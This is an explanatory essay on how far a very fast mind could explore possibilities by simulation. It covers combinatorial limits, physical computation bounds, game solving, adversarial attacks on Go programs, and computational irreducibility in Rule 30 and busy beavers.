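# How far a fast mind can explore possibilities by simulation

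## The assumption, and the size of the spaces

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. Some forecasts of what one could do assume that it could learn by simulation instead of waiting for real events. In its strongest form, the assumption is that a mind that thinks millions of times faster than a human, with computing power to match, could simulate every way that evolution, a science or an art might go. For example, biologists grow bacteria for years to see what evolves. On this assumption, the fast mind could find out within hours, and its simulations would also cover all the possible bacteria that never existed.

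A process's possibility space is the set of all outcomes it could produce. All games of chess form one, and so do all proteins of a given length. The assumption is that a superintelligence would be fast enough, or the spaces small enough, for exhaustive search, which means checking every member of a space or proving that the unchecked ones cannot matter. Neither Laplace nor Bostrom, the two writers who contributed most to the idea, stated it this bluntly. But it is precise enough to test by arithmetic, and much of the appeal of weaker claims comes from it.

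### Laplace's intellect and Bostrom's fast mind

The idea dates back at least to 1814, when the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *Essay on probabilities*, imagined an intelligence that knew, at one instant, every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and could analyse all these data. For such an intelligence "nothing would be uncertain and the future, as the past, would be present". Laplace took astronomy as his model. Alexis Clairaut had calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb the orbit of Halley's comet and predicted that it would next pass near the sun in early April 1759, and it returned that year. Laplace held that a single molecule of air follows a path just as certain as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different.

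He introduced this intelligence to explain why people need probability theory, not to forecast that anyone would build it. He thought the human mind would always remain infinitely far from it. He assumed it had complete knowledge of the laws and the present state, and the capacity to calculate. A faster computer supplies only that capacity.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made that capacity the subject of a forecast in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). A reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises the kinds he distinguished. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot do at all. The case for speed comes from hardware: by the figures in the guide, electronic components run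 about ten million times faster than neurons and communicate about two million times faster. Bostrom's own illustration, in a passage that Milan (2024), in *On the potential of superfast minds*, reproduces, is a human brain emulated on a computer. At 10,000 times normal speed it reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times normal speed it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. (The sum is about right. A million times eight hours is a little over 900 years.)

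The outside world would seem very slow to such a mind. In Bostrom's example, a mind running 10,000 times faster sees a dropped teacup fall towards the carpet for hours. At a million times faster, a laboratory culture that needs one day to grow would take more than 2,700 years by the mind's own clock. I think simulation is attractive mostly because a fast mind that has to wait for experiments wastes nearly all of its speed.

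In a short essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) suggested that human brain power is arguably the main limit on the pace of civilization. If so, faster brains should speed up everything else, provided they can simulate what they would otherwise have to wait for.

Bostrom's most concrete figures for simulation come from an even earlier paper, *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2001). He used an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10^42 operations per second. He estimated that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10^32 to 10^35 operations, which the planet-sized computer would finish in a ten-millionth of a second or less. He called simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level obviously infeasible, and his simulation would fill in microscopic detail only when somebody inside it was about to look.

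That is the computation needed for one history. Suppose histories differ at a number of turning points, each with two possible outcomes. With 48 turning points there are 2^48 histories, and at the upper end of Bostrom's estimate the planetary-mass computer would need most of a year to simulate them all. With 100 turning points, which is fewer than human history has had, it would need about 4 × 10^15 years, nearly 300,000 times the age of the universe.

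A more recent and weaker claim does not require an AI to examine every possibility. In a published conversation (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, argues that most things in nature have a stable structure that evolved and survived over time, so they should contain some pattern that a neural network could learn. His examples are the behaviour of a cell, the shape of a mountain and the orbit of a planet. An AI that had learned the pattern could leave most of a space unexamined. The argument seems weaker for outcomes that depend on an accident, because they may have no stable structure to learn.

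### Four tasks

"Exploring the possibilities" can mean any of four tasks: listing every outcome, sampling typical outcomes, predicting the one outcome that will occur, or finding one outcome that is good enough. A pack of 52 cards shows how much these tasks differ in difficulty. The cards can lie in about 8 × 10^67 orders, too many for anyone ever to list. Anyone can sample those orders by shuffling well. A person at the table can't predict the order that the next shuffle will produce, though it might be possible with a high-speed camera and a slow dealer. Finding an order with the four aces on top takes half a minute with the cards face up.

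So a limit on one task need not limit the others. The two outcomes of a coin toss are easy to list, but predicting which will occur is still hard. Astronomers predict eclipses without listing the alternatives. Some of the tasks are linked, since listing every member of a space and scoring each one would also identify the best. But finding the best does not require listing them all, and much practical work needs only an outcome that is good enough.

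Engineers can find useful proteins without listing every possible one. A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically several hundred units long, and life mainly uses 20 kinds. A chain of 300 units has about 10^390 possible sequences. As the review *Machine Learning for Protein Engineering* points out, there will never be enough resources to make them all, but the search for useful ones is not hopeless. The biologist John Maynard Smith observed that natural selection can work only if functional proteins are a small change away from other functional proteins. An engineer can therefore start from a protein with a little of the desired activity and test variants close to it. This is heuristic search, which means using rules or learned judgement to check a small, well-chosen part of a space. The engineer learns nothing certain about the rest of the space, which may contain something far better.

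### Three obstacles

Combinatorial explosion is the exponential growth in the number of possible outcomes as a process gains choices or parts, each of which multiplies the total. *Scientific discovery as a combinatorial optimisation problem* gives the example of DNA, whose strands are made from four kinds of unit. There are about 10^18 different strands of just 30 units, and if a chemist printed each as a spot five thousandths of a millimetre across, the spots would cover 29 square kilometres. Even a few changes to a known starting point can produce a huge number of variants. A protein of 300 units has 5,700 variants that differ from it in one unit, about 16 million that differ in two and about 30 billion that differ in three. Combinatorial explosion makes it impractical to list every outcome, but it is still possible to sample them. It prevents a search from finding good outcomes only where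 they are rare and there is no information to guide the search towards them.

Computational irreducibility can be an obstacle even when there is only one path to follow. A process is irreducible when no method finds its later state in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. The orbit of a planet around a lone star is reducible, because a formula gives the planet's position on any date, and a date a million years away takes hardly more computation than one next week. The physicist Stephen Wolfram, in *Can AI Solve Science?*, treats irreducibility as a hard limit on what AI can do for science, because even when a system's rules are known, the only general way to learn what they imply for an irreducible system is to run them. A faster machine still helps in proportion to its speed, so one that is a million times faster gets through a million times as many steps. Running extra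 machines in parallel helps much less, since each step needs the result of the one before. If the process is itself fast, the simulation may be slower than the process. All the molecules in a drop of water move at once, and a computer that spends many operations on each of them can fall far behind.

Historical contingency is the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Its opposite is convergence, the arrival at similar outcomes from different histories. Contingency can arise even under exact laws through chaos, in which small differences in the starting state grow until they change the large-scale outcome. In a simple example from *Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020), a rule squares a number, subtracts 1.9, and repeats once a second. From a start of 0.5, the value jumps about between −2 and 2 and never settles into a repeating pattern. If the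 starting value is wrong by one ten-billionth, the forecast stays within 50 percent of the truth for 49 seconds. A measurement a million times finer extends this to 74 seconds, but more thinking can't make up for missing precision. The prediction horizon is the time beyond which a forecast is no better than a guess from long-run averages. Sampling still works past the horizon, since running the rule from a slightly wrong start gives a typical sequence, though not the one that will occur.

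The same paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at planning, which follows only if planning depends on long-range prediction. Biologists also disagree about how contingent life's history has been. Dryden, Thomson and White (2008), in *How much of protein sequence space has been explored by life*, argue that life may have tried every functional kind of protein, which would leave contingency no role at the molecular level.

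### The arithmetic of listing

A small protein of 100 amino acids has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 1.3 × 10^130. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* reports that a collection of such proteins with the mass of the Earth would contain at most 3.3 × 10^47 different sequences.

A computer doesn't have to build the molecules, so it might do better. *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), by Seth Lloyd of MIT, calculates the maximum speed physics allows, however good the engineering. It starts from a theorem of quantum mechanics that a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E to pass into a distinguishable state, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Flipping a bit is such a change, so the system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Lloyd set E to all the energy in one kilogram of matter,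 which by E = mc² is about 9 × 10^16 joules. This gives a limit of 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

Dividing the energy among many processors does not raise this figure, because each processor then runs proportionally slower. One fast mind therefore has no advantage at listing over many slow ones with the same total energy. Lloyd did not guarantee that anyone will ever reach the limit, and conventional laptops use only an infinitesimal fraction of their energy for logic. *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (Sandberg, 2018) likewise finds present computing far from the physical limits on processing speed. The argument against listing still holds if machines become much faster.

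At one operation per sequence, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need about 2 × 10^79 seconds to go through every possible 100-unit protein. The universe is about 4 × 10^17 seconds old. The search would really take much longer, because one operation isn't enough even to write a sequence down.

A second paper by Lloyd, *Computational capacity of the universe*, applied the same rule to all the matter within the cosmic horizon since the big bang. The total is roughly the square of the universe's age in Planck times (5.4 × 10^-44 seconds each). That gives about 10^120 operations, on about 10^90 bits if gravity stores none. Lloyd ignored factors such as 2 and π, so only the exponent means much. At one operation per protein, all that matter would have covered every chain of 92 units, but only about one in ten billion of the 100-unit chains.

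Lloyd pointed out that the same totals are a lower bound on what a quantum computer would need to simulate the universe directly. A computer built from part of the universe would fall short of them, so it could not simulate the whole in full detail, let alone run through the alternatives. Laplace's intellect, if it is a machine, would therefore have to be outside the universe it predicts.

Waiting does not help much either. *Universal Limits on Computation*, by Krauss and Starkman, calculates a limit on the information that could be processed in the entire future. The accelerating expansion of the universe carries distant matter out of reach, and the paper finds that a civilization could gather at most about 3.5 × 10^67 joules at any one place. Processing a bit takes a minimum amount of energy that depends on the temperature, and in an accelerating universe a computer cannot cool below a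 certain temperature without constantly using more energy. Dividing the total energy by the minimum per bit at that temperature gives a limit of 1.35 × 10^120 bits. Bits processed and operations performed are different quantities, but this limit is about the same size as the one for past operations.

The estimates above are for listing every possibility. A quantum computer could instead use Grover's algorithm, which finds a marked item in an unordered collection in a number of steps that grows only with the square root of the collection's size. For the 100-unit proteins, that means around 10^65 steps. If each step took one operation, Lloyd's one-kilogram computer would need a few million years, compared with 10^79 seconds for listing. This search would make no use of the arrangement of neighbouring proteins that Maynard Smith noticed.

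### What a speed-up adds to a branching search

Suppose that a process offers b choices at every step. Following all of them d steps ahead means examining b^d sequences, so a mind that can examine N sequences in the time available reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b.

A mind k times faster can examine kN sequences. Since log(kN) = log k + log N, its depth is

d = log N / log b + log k / log b.

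A k-fold speed-up adds log k / log b steps, whether the slower mind could see three steps ahead or thirty. A common round figure for the number of legal moves in a chess position is 35. With b = 35, a million-fold speed-up adds 6 / 1.544, or about 3.9 steps, which is roughly two moves by each player.

| Choices per step (b) | Steps added by a 1,000-fold speed-up | By a million-fold speed-up | By a 10^50-fold speed-up |
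|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.0 | 19.9 | 166.1 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 38.4 |
| 35 | 1.9 | 3.9 | 32.4 |

The row for 20 choices applies to proteins. A million-fold speed-up lets a computer complete the list for chains four or five units longer than before. Chaos follows a rule of the same form, with measurement precision in place of speed. In the squaring example, an error grows by a factor of about 1.74 per second on average, so a million-fold gain in precision allows log 10^6 / log 1.74, or about 25, extra seconds of prediction.

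Because log b is in the denominator, cutting the number of choices increases depth far more than adding speed does. A chess player who considered only six of the 35 moves at every turn would see about twice as far ahead on the same hardware. To double the depth by speed alone, a player who examines a billion positions would have to examine a billion billion. The smaller search is reliable only if the ignored moves were not worth examining.

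## Board games: playing well without checking every game

Board games are the easiest place to check whether a search can safely ignore most moves. In checkers, Othello, chess and Go, the rules are exact, chance plays no part and both players see the whole board. A computer can simulate any game perfectly, so the only obstacle to exploring them all is the huge number of possible games.

The four games differ enormously in their number of possible positions. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) gives an exact count for checkers, about 5 × 10^20, and puts chess between 10^40 and 10^50. *Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023) uses an earlier estimate of about 10^28 for Othello. Each of the 361 points on a Go board can be empty, black or white, which allows 3^361, or about 1.7 × 10^172, arrangements. Roughly one in 80 of these is legal. John Tromp published the exact count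 of legal positions, about 2 × 10^170, in 2016.

| Game | Possible positions | Result with perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 5 × 10^20 | Draw (proof in 2007) |
| Othello | about 10^28 | Draw (proof in 2023) |
| Chess | 10^40 to 10^50 | Unknown |
| Go | about 2 × 10^170 | Unknown |

### Weak and strong solutions

The value of a position is the result that follows if neither player makes a mistake from there on. A strong solution gives the value of every position that legal play can reach, and a best move in each. A weak solution gives the value of the starting position and a strategy that secures at least that result against any replies. If a game is a draw from the start and the opponent blunders, the strategy in a weak solution will still never lose, but it may miss a chance to win. Checkers and Othello are both weakly solved.

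A strong solution takes far more computation, mostly because it has to cover games that both players play badly. *Semi-Strongly Solved* (Takizawa, 2024) proposed a compromise that covers only the positions that can arise when one side keeps to its best moves and the other plays anything at all. For Connect Four, that meant covering 9,074 times fewer positions than a strong solution.

A proof can sometimes show which player can win a game without any search. In Hex, two players each try to connect their own pair of opposite sides of a board, and a draw is impossible. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy. The first player could place a stone anywhere and then follow that same strategy as if moving second. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so the first player would win too, which is a contradiction. The first player must therefore have a winning strategy on a board of any size,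 though the proof doesn't show what it is. Nobody has found such a proof for chess, or for Go with the compensation points that tournaments give the second player, so search is the only known way to settle those games.

### How the checkers proof avoided most positions

Schaeffer's team at the University of Alberta began work on checkers in 1989, starting from the end of the game. Their program listed every position with one piece on the board, where the side with the piece has won. Play from a two-piece position leads either to a capture, which gives a one-piece position with a known value, or to a repetition, which is a draw. The values of three-piece positions follow from those of two-piece positions, and so on. By 2005 the tables held the values of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. Checkers players must capture whenever they can, so most games quickly reach a position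 in the tables.

The tables also give an example of how little depth a speed-up adds. The tables for up to eight pieces took seven years to compute, from 1989 to 1996. In 2001, newer computers repeated the work in a month. But going from eight pieces to ten multiplied the number of positions by almost 90, which roughly cancelled the gain.

The team then searched forward from the opening. A managing program built a tree of moves and replies and picked the positions that still had to be evaluated. It sent each one to Chinook, the team's playing program, which typically searched for about 15 seconds. If Chinook proved nothing, a second program, designed for proofs, searched for another 100 seconds. The search along a line of play stopped once it reached the tables.

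Most of the saving came from pruning, which means leaving out branches that cannot change the result. In checkers, Black can open by moving from square 9 to square 13, written 9–13. The search showed that White's reply 22–17 leads to a draw. To prove that 9–13 is a draw, the program had to show that none of White's other replies wins for White, but it did not have to check whether any of them loses.

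Once one of Black's first moves was known to draw, the others mattered only if one of them won. To rule out a win for a move, the program needed just one White reply that held the draw, and it could ignore White's other replies and everything that might follow them. The same reasoning applies at every level of the tree. In the best case, a search d moves deep with b choices at each move shrinks from b^d positions to b^(d/2), because the program has to check all of one side's moves but only one good reply to each. On the team's deliberately optimistic assumptions about checkers, pruning alone would cut about 8^47 positions, or 3 × 10^42, to around 10^21, and the tables had to provide the remaining reduction.

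Pruning works this well only if the search tries the right reply first. For Black's opening move 12–16, one White reply would have left a single line to analyse. Human experts thought this line won for Black, and the team's preliminary analysis supported this view, so the team proved seven lines after a different reply instead.

Chinook's estimates guided the work in a similar way. The manager first built a proof that counted every position with a fairly good score as a win and every position with a fairly bad score as a loss. It then repeatedly raised the threshold and repaired the proof until only proven wins counted as wins, so a bad estimate could waste time but not make the final result wrong.

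The forward search took about 10^14 computations. With the tables included, the total is about one computation for every three or four million positions in the game. Some of the work was still unnecessary. The manager ordered 15.1 million searches, but the smallest version of the proof needs only 3.3 million of them. The team could identify the unnecessary searches only after completing the proof.

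### Othello, and the price of solving chess

Takizawa's proof for Othello also used guesses to decide what to prove. The game starts with 60 empty squares. After ten moves there are 2,958,551 different positions, counting mirror images and rotations once. Edax, an existing program, spent ten seconds estimating the result of each. Takizawa selected 2,587 positions whose estimated results, if correct, would together make the starting position a draw. Proving those estimates required solving about 1.5 billion later positions with 36 empty squares. Whenever an estimate was wrong, another algorithm identified the extra positions that needed solving.

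In total Edax searched about 1.5 × 10^18 positions, or one for every 6.5 billion in the game. At the speed Takizawa measured, a single three-gigahertz processor core would have needed about 1,300 years.

In 2026 Elon Musk wrote that only a tiny number of chess moves are not stupid, and that chess will one day be fully solved. In *Elon Musk affirme que les échecs seront « entièrement résolus »*, Dornbusch (2026) accepts the first claim, since chess engines do rely on discarding most moves early, but points out that "solved" has a much stricter meaning. In solving Othello, for example, a large part of the computation was spent on positions where one side already seemed clearly ahead, and Takizawa concluded that no margin of apparent advantage would have made it safe to skip them. Some of these positions took Edax a surprisingly long time, and Takizawa suspects that Edax's rating formula makes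 systematic errors in positions that hardly ever occur in real games.

The exact results for chess so far are tables for the endings. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man completed the first free set for up to seven pieces, as revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. According to Lichess's *Op1*, there are about 4.2 × 10^14 legal positions with seven pieces and about 3.8 × 10^16 with eight. In 2025 the site worked with Marc Bourzutschky to put online a 63-tebibyte set covering the eight-piece positions in which a white pawn and a black pawn face each other on the same file. These make up 1.3 percent of all eight-piece positions but about half of the eight-piece endings in actual games.

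Chess starts with 32 pieces, and Lichess does not expect complete tables for chess positions with even eight pieces soon. De Man, writing as syzygy in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, has a program that could in principle compute them on ordinary hardware, but he doubts that anyone will finish before the end of 2030.

The two solved games allow a very rough estimate for the others, though two games are thin evidence for a pattern. In both, the exponent of the work was about two-thirds of the exponent of the number of positions (14 against nearly 21 for checkers, and 18 against 28 for Othello). On the same pattern, a weak solution of chess would take between 10^26 and 10^34 steps. Even the low end is around 100 million times Takizawa's computation, but it is tiny compared with the roughly 10^50 operations a one-kilogram computer could perform each second at the limits of physics. Go would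 take more than 10^110 steps, which would keep the same computer running for far longer than the age of the universe. A superintelligence with far better hardware than ours might well solve chess by search, but to solve Go it would probably need a mathematical shortcut that nobody has found.

### Strong play from a few positions

Playing Go well takes very little search. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, becomes superhuman at 64 visits per move. A visit is one pass down the search tree and usually examines one new position.

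KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each legal move, as a guess at which moves deserve attention, and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses this network over many visits. Each visit starts at the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in the tree. The network evaluates that position, and the search includes the estimate in the average for each move that led there. After the last visit, the program generally plays the move with the most visits.

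On the way down, the search picks the move a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)).

Q(a) is the average estimate for the move, P(a) is the network's probability for it, n(a) is the number of visits it has had, N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position, and c is a constant. The second term favours moves that the network rates as likely and that have had few visits. Suppose two moves have the same average, and the network gives one a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.001. The search will not try the second move until it has tried the first about 500 times, so a search limited to 64 visits will never try it.

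The network learns from self-play, playing games against copies of itself. After each game, training adjusts the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured and its estimates towards the actual result, so later searches start from better guesses.

DeepMind's 2018 paper on AlphaZero reports that it searched about 60,000 chess positions per second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish, a leading conventional engine. AlphaZero won 155 of their 1,000 games and lost six. It could examine a thousandth as many positions and still win more games because its network was much better at choosing which ones to examine.

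That contrast no longer holds, because since 2020 Stockfish has also used a neural network to value positions, one small enough to keep its search fast. Its best-known rival is still Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaZero. As of 2026, both are far stronger than any human. In Go, the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026, but with a head start of two stones. According to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, he had five hours for the deciding game, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Most people in the Go world had still expected him to win at most one game.

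### Beating a superhuman program with bad Go

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. Its search predicted KataGo's replies by querying KataGo's own network instead of assuming good replies. The program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, but it loses to human amateurs.

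The adversary wins with a "cyclic attack", in which it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to carry it out without a computer.

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first, which KataGo's developer had already tried, was to start a small share of the training games from cyclic positions. For the second, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The third was to change the type of network. KataGo's network analyses the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this might make it misjudge large rings. The researchers instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

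Each defence worked against the attacks that the program had trained on, and each failed against newly trained attackers:

| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on cyclic positions (December 2023) | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on cyclic positions (December 2023) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on more such positions (May 2024) | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
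| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating a position. Training the attacker took 6 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

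More search helped the defender, sometimes a lot. The separately trained attacker won 81 percent of games when the defender made 512 visits per move, but only 4 percent when it made 4,096. Speed can therefore make up for some bad judgement. But the attack with the larger ring still won more than half its games when the defender made 65,536 visits per move, about a thousand times what superhuman play requires.

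Self-play is a plausible cause of this weakness. A program that trains only against itself will rarely see an opponent waste moves on building a strange ring, so training does little to correct its estimates of such positions. The search then uses those estimates to decide which branches to skip. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause because changing the type of network did not remove the weakness, though they do not rule out that a deeper transformer would.

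Lack of exposure can't be the whole explanation, though, because the defended programs trained on many cyclic positions and still lost to variants that human players find no harder to handle. They had learned the examples but not the general idea, and Go allows far more variants than anyone could add to the training games. A weak solution could not have such a gap, because its strategy has a proven answer to everything the opponent can do, including moves that no sensible player would make.

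A search that skips nearly the whole tree can still be superhuman at finding good enough moves. Guaranteeing a result requires a proof that accounts for every branch, by search or by argument. The value of that guarantee depends on the opponent. *Tablebase suggestion* (Jouni and syzygy, 2026), a computer-chess forum discussion, reports 50,000 fast games between two copies of Stockfish, one of which had exact tables for every ending with up to six pieces. The copy with the tables scored 50.2 percent, an edge small enough to be chance. Neither copy was looking for positions that the other would misjudge, whereas KataGo's adversary was, and KataGo lost almost every game against it.

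## Simple programs whose future has no known shortcut

A Go program gets most of its strength from ignoring branches, but some processes don't branch. A cellular automaton, for example, is a row of cells, each black or white, with a fixed rule that turns each row into the next, so every starting row has exactly one future. Anyone can find that future by applying the rule enough times, and the question is whether there is a quicker way.

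In an elementary cellular automaton, the new colour of a cell depends on three cells in the row above: the one directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. Three cells can form eight colour patterns, and a rule assigns a new colour to each pattern, so there are 2^8, or 256, elementary rules. In the early 1980s Stephen Wolfram ran them all on a computer. It was an exhaustive search of a tiny possibility space, and it turned up Rule 30, whose complicated behaviour he had not expected. With 1 for black and 0 for white, Rule 30 is:

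| Three cells above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom line, read as a binary number, is 30. From a single black cell, the first rows are:

| Step | Row | Centre cell |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000010000 | 1 |
| 1 | 000111000 | 1 |
| 2 | 001100100 | 0 |
| 3 | 011011110 | 1 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 1 |

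At step 2 the centre cell has 111 above it, so it becomes white. At step 3 it has 100 above it, so it becomes black again. The next three centre cells are 1, 1 and 0, and the rest of the column looks random. Finding the centre cell at step n this way takes about n²/2 cell updates, because cells further out cannot affect it in time. For step one billion, that is 5 × 10^17 updates.

### Wolfram's argument about AI and science

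Wolfram thinks that Rule 30 is computationally irreducible, and that irreducible processes are everywhere in nature. He bases this on his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that everything that happens is a computation, and that no computation, whether in a brain, an AI or a storm, is more sophisticated than those many ordinary systems already perform. A predictor that could always jump ahead of such a system would have to be more sophisticated than the system, so on this view no such predictor can exist. The principle is a hypothesis about the world, and nobody has derived it from anything more basic.

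Wolfram adds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", aspects that someone can predict with limited effort. Science would hardly be possible without these pockets. It has developed within them, and he expects AI to find more.

Parts of Rule 30's own pattern have shortcuts. The web page *Rule 30*, from the amateur project Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, describes the diagonal lines of cells that run parallel to the pattern's right edge. Each diagonal repeats with a period that is a power of two. The 54th repeats every 4,194,304 rows, so anyone who has stored one period can look up its colour in any later row. This does not help predict the centre column, because the column reaches the nth diagonal at step n, and the periods become far too long to be useful.

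To test whether AI can find pockets where a shortcut exists, Wolfram trained a neural network with about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of a cellular automaton. The network had to predict the rest of each pattern from its top half. Its predictions were right where the behaviour was simple but only vaguely right where it was complicated, and small errors made everything after them wrong. He got similar results with three bodies moving under one another's gravity.

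These failures are weak evidence for irreducibility. The networks were small, and a network can miss a shortcut that exists. Wolfram wrote in 2024 that he would not be surprised if later methods did much better. He also expected irreducibility to make it hard for AI to help much at the frontier of mathematics, where many possible steps branch off from every theorem. By October 2026, AI systems had resolved long-standing open conjectures (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026, *At the Limits of Computability*). Either the proofs that mathematicians want lie in pockets of reducibility more often than he supposed, or AI can do more irreducible work than he allowed for.

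His argument depends most on a question he raises himself, which is whether people might only ever want to know the reducible things. He answers that we don't always get to choose, because we have to deal with some problems that arise in nature. But he also suggests that neural networks succeed at predicting how proteins fold partly because biologists care about the general shape and not the position of every atom. So even though irreducibility would stop a superintelligence from knowing everything about a system, it might still know most of what anybody asks.

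### What has a proof and what does not

The best-established results concern Rule 110, another elementary rule. Matthew Cook proved that it can carry out any computation a computer can. It produces small patterns that move across a repeating background, and he arranged them so that their collisions perform the steps of a program. In *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, Noronha (2026) reproduced Rule 110 by alternating three trivial rules along the row, and more than 90 percent of random starting rows settled into it.

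Cook's construction was very slow, which left open the possibility that predicting Rule 110 is easy in practice. In 2006, Turlough Neary and Damien Woods largely ruled this out with a much faster construction. It shows that predicting Rule 110 is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. If many processors working in parallel could drastically cut the time for Rule 110, they could do so for every problem of this kind. Most computer scientists believe that is impossible, but no one has proved it.

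The work of predicting the position of a planet around a lone star grows only with the number of digits in the date. No single method can provide this kind of shortcut for every starting row of Rule 110. Rule 110 can imitate any computer efficiently, so such a method would compress exponentially long computations into polynomial ones, which the time hierarchy theorem of 1965 rules out.

This is still weaker than Wolfram's claim. It guarantees that some starting rows are hard, but it does not rule out that others are easy or that smaller savings are possible. No comparable proof exists for Rule 30.

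Irreducibility also has no single agreed definition. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, point out that the standard theory measures how work grows with the length of the input. That measure does not apply to a process with one fixed start, such as Rule 30 from a single black cell. Defining irreducibility by the fastest possible method is also difficult, because Manuel Blum proved that for some problems, every algorithm can be replaced by a significantly faster one. Whether a method is a shortcut also depends on how steps are counted. Rule 30 takes n steps to reach row n if all the cells change at once, but a computer that updates one cell at a time needs about n²/2 operations for the centre cell. A method that took n operations would be a huge shortcut by the second count but no shortcut by the first.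 Zenil and colleagues prefer to read irreducibility as the claim that in general nobody knows a shortcut, which leaves open whether one exists.

### The Rule 30 prizes

Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about the centre column: whether it never settles into a repeating pattern, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether computing the nth cell takes at least about n steps of computation. The third question is directly about irreducibility, but even if the answer is yes, a method could exist that needs 500 million times less computation than direct running at step one billion.

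All three were still open in October 2026, according to the Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler page. Wolfram's team has computed a billion cells of the column without finding a repetition, but it could start repeating later.

Mathematicians have made partial progress. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, proved that the centre column never becomes permanently white or permanently black. The proof applies the rule sideways, using the fact that the colours of a new cell and of the cells above and above-right of it determine the colour of the cell above-left. So anyone who knows the right half of a starting row and the whole future of its centre cell can work out the left half. If the centre stays white for ever, the left half must have a black cell at every second position, endlessly, unless the row is entirely white. A row with a finite, nonzero number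 of black cells can't meet this condition, and every row that grows from a single black cell is of this kind. The proof for a column that stays black is similar. The next simplest pattern, strict alternation of black and white, is still unsolved.

On the second question, *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves that if coin tosses set the starting row, every later centre cell is black with probability exactly one half. The proof does not cover the prize's single-cell start. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) rules out some very simple shortcuts. It shows that a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states and no other memory, would need at least 8,191 states to output the nth centre cell after reading the binary digits of n from last to first.

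### Busy beavers: a limit that no speed removes

Even if Rule 30 has no shortcut, a faster computer still gets further along the column. The busy beaver problem has a different kind of limit. It concerns Turing machines, idealised computers with an endless tape of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1. At every step the machine reads one cell, and that symbol and its current state determine what it writes there, which way it moves and which state comes next. Some machines eventually halt, and others run for ever. The busy beaver value for n states is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine can take before halting when it starts on a tape of zeros.

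The Busy Beaver value is the largest number of steps that a halting machine with a given number of states can take. For two, three and four states, the values are 6, 21 and 107. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps, which a modern computer can run almost instantly. Researchers did not prove until 2024 that no other five-state machine halts later. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes the proof, which the proof checker Coq has verified. The proof removes duplicates and irrelevant variants from nearly 17 trillion machines, then decides whether each of the remaining 181,385,789 halts.

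Running a machine can show that it halts but not that it runs forever, so most of the effort went into proofs of non-halting. General methods dealt with all but 13 machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps before it enters an endless loop. Lloyd's one-kilogram computer, running at the limits of physics, would take about ten seconds to reach the loop.

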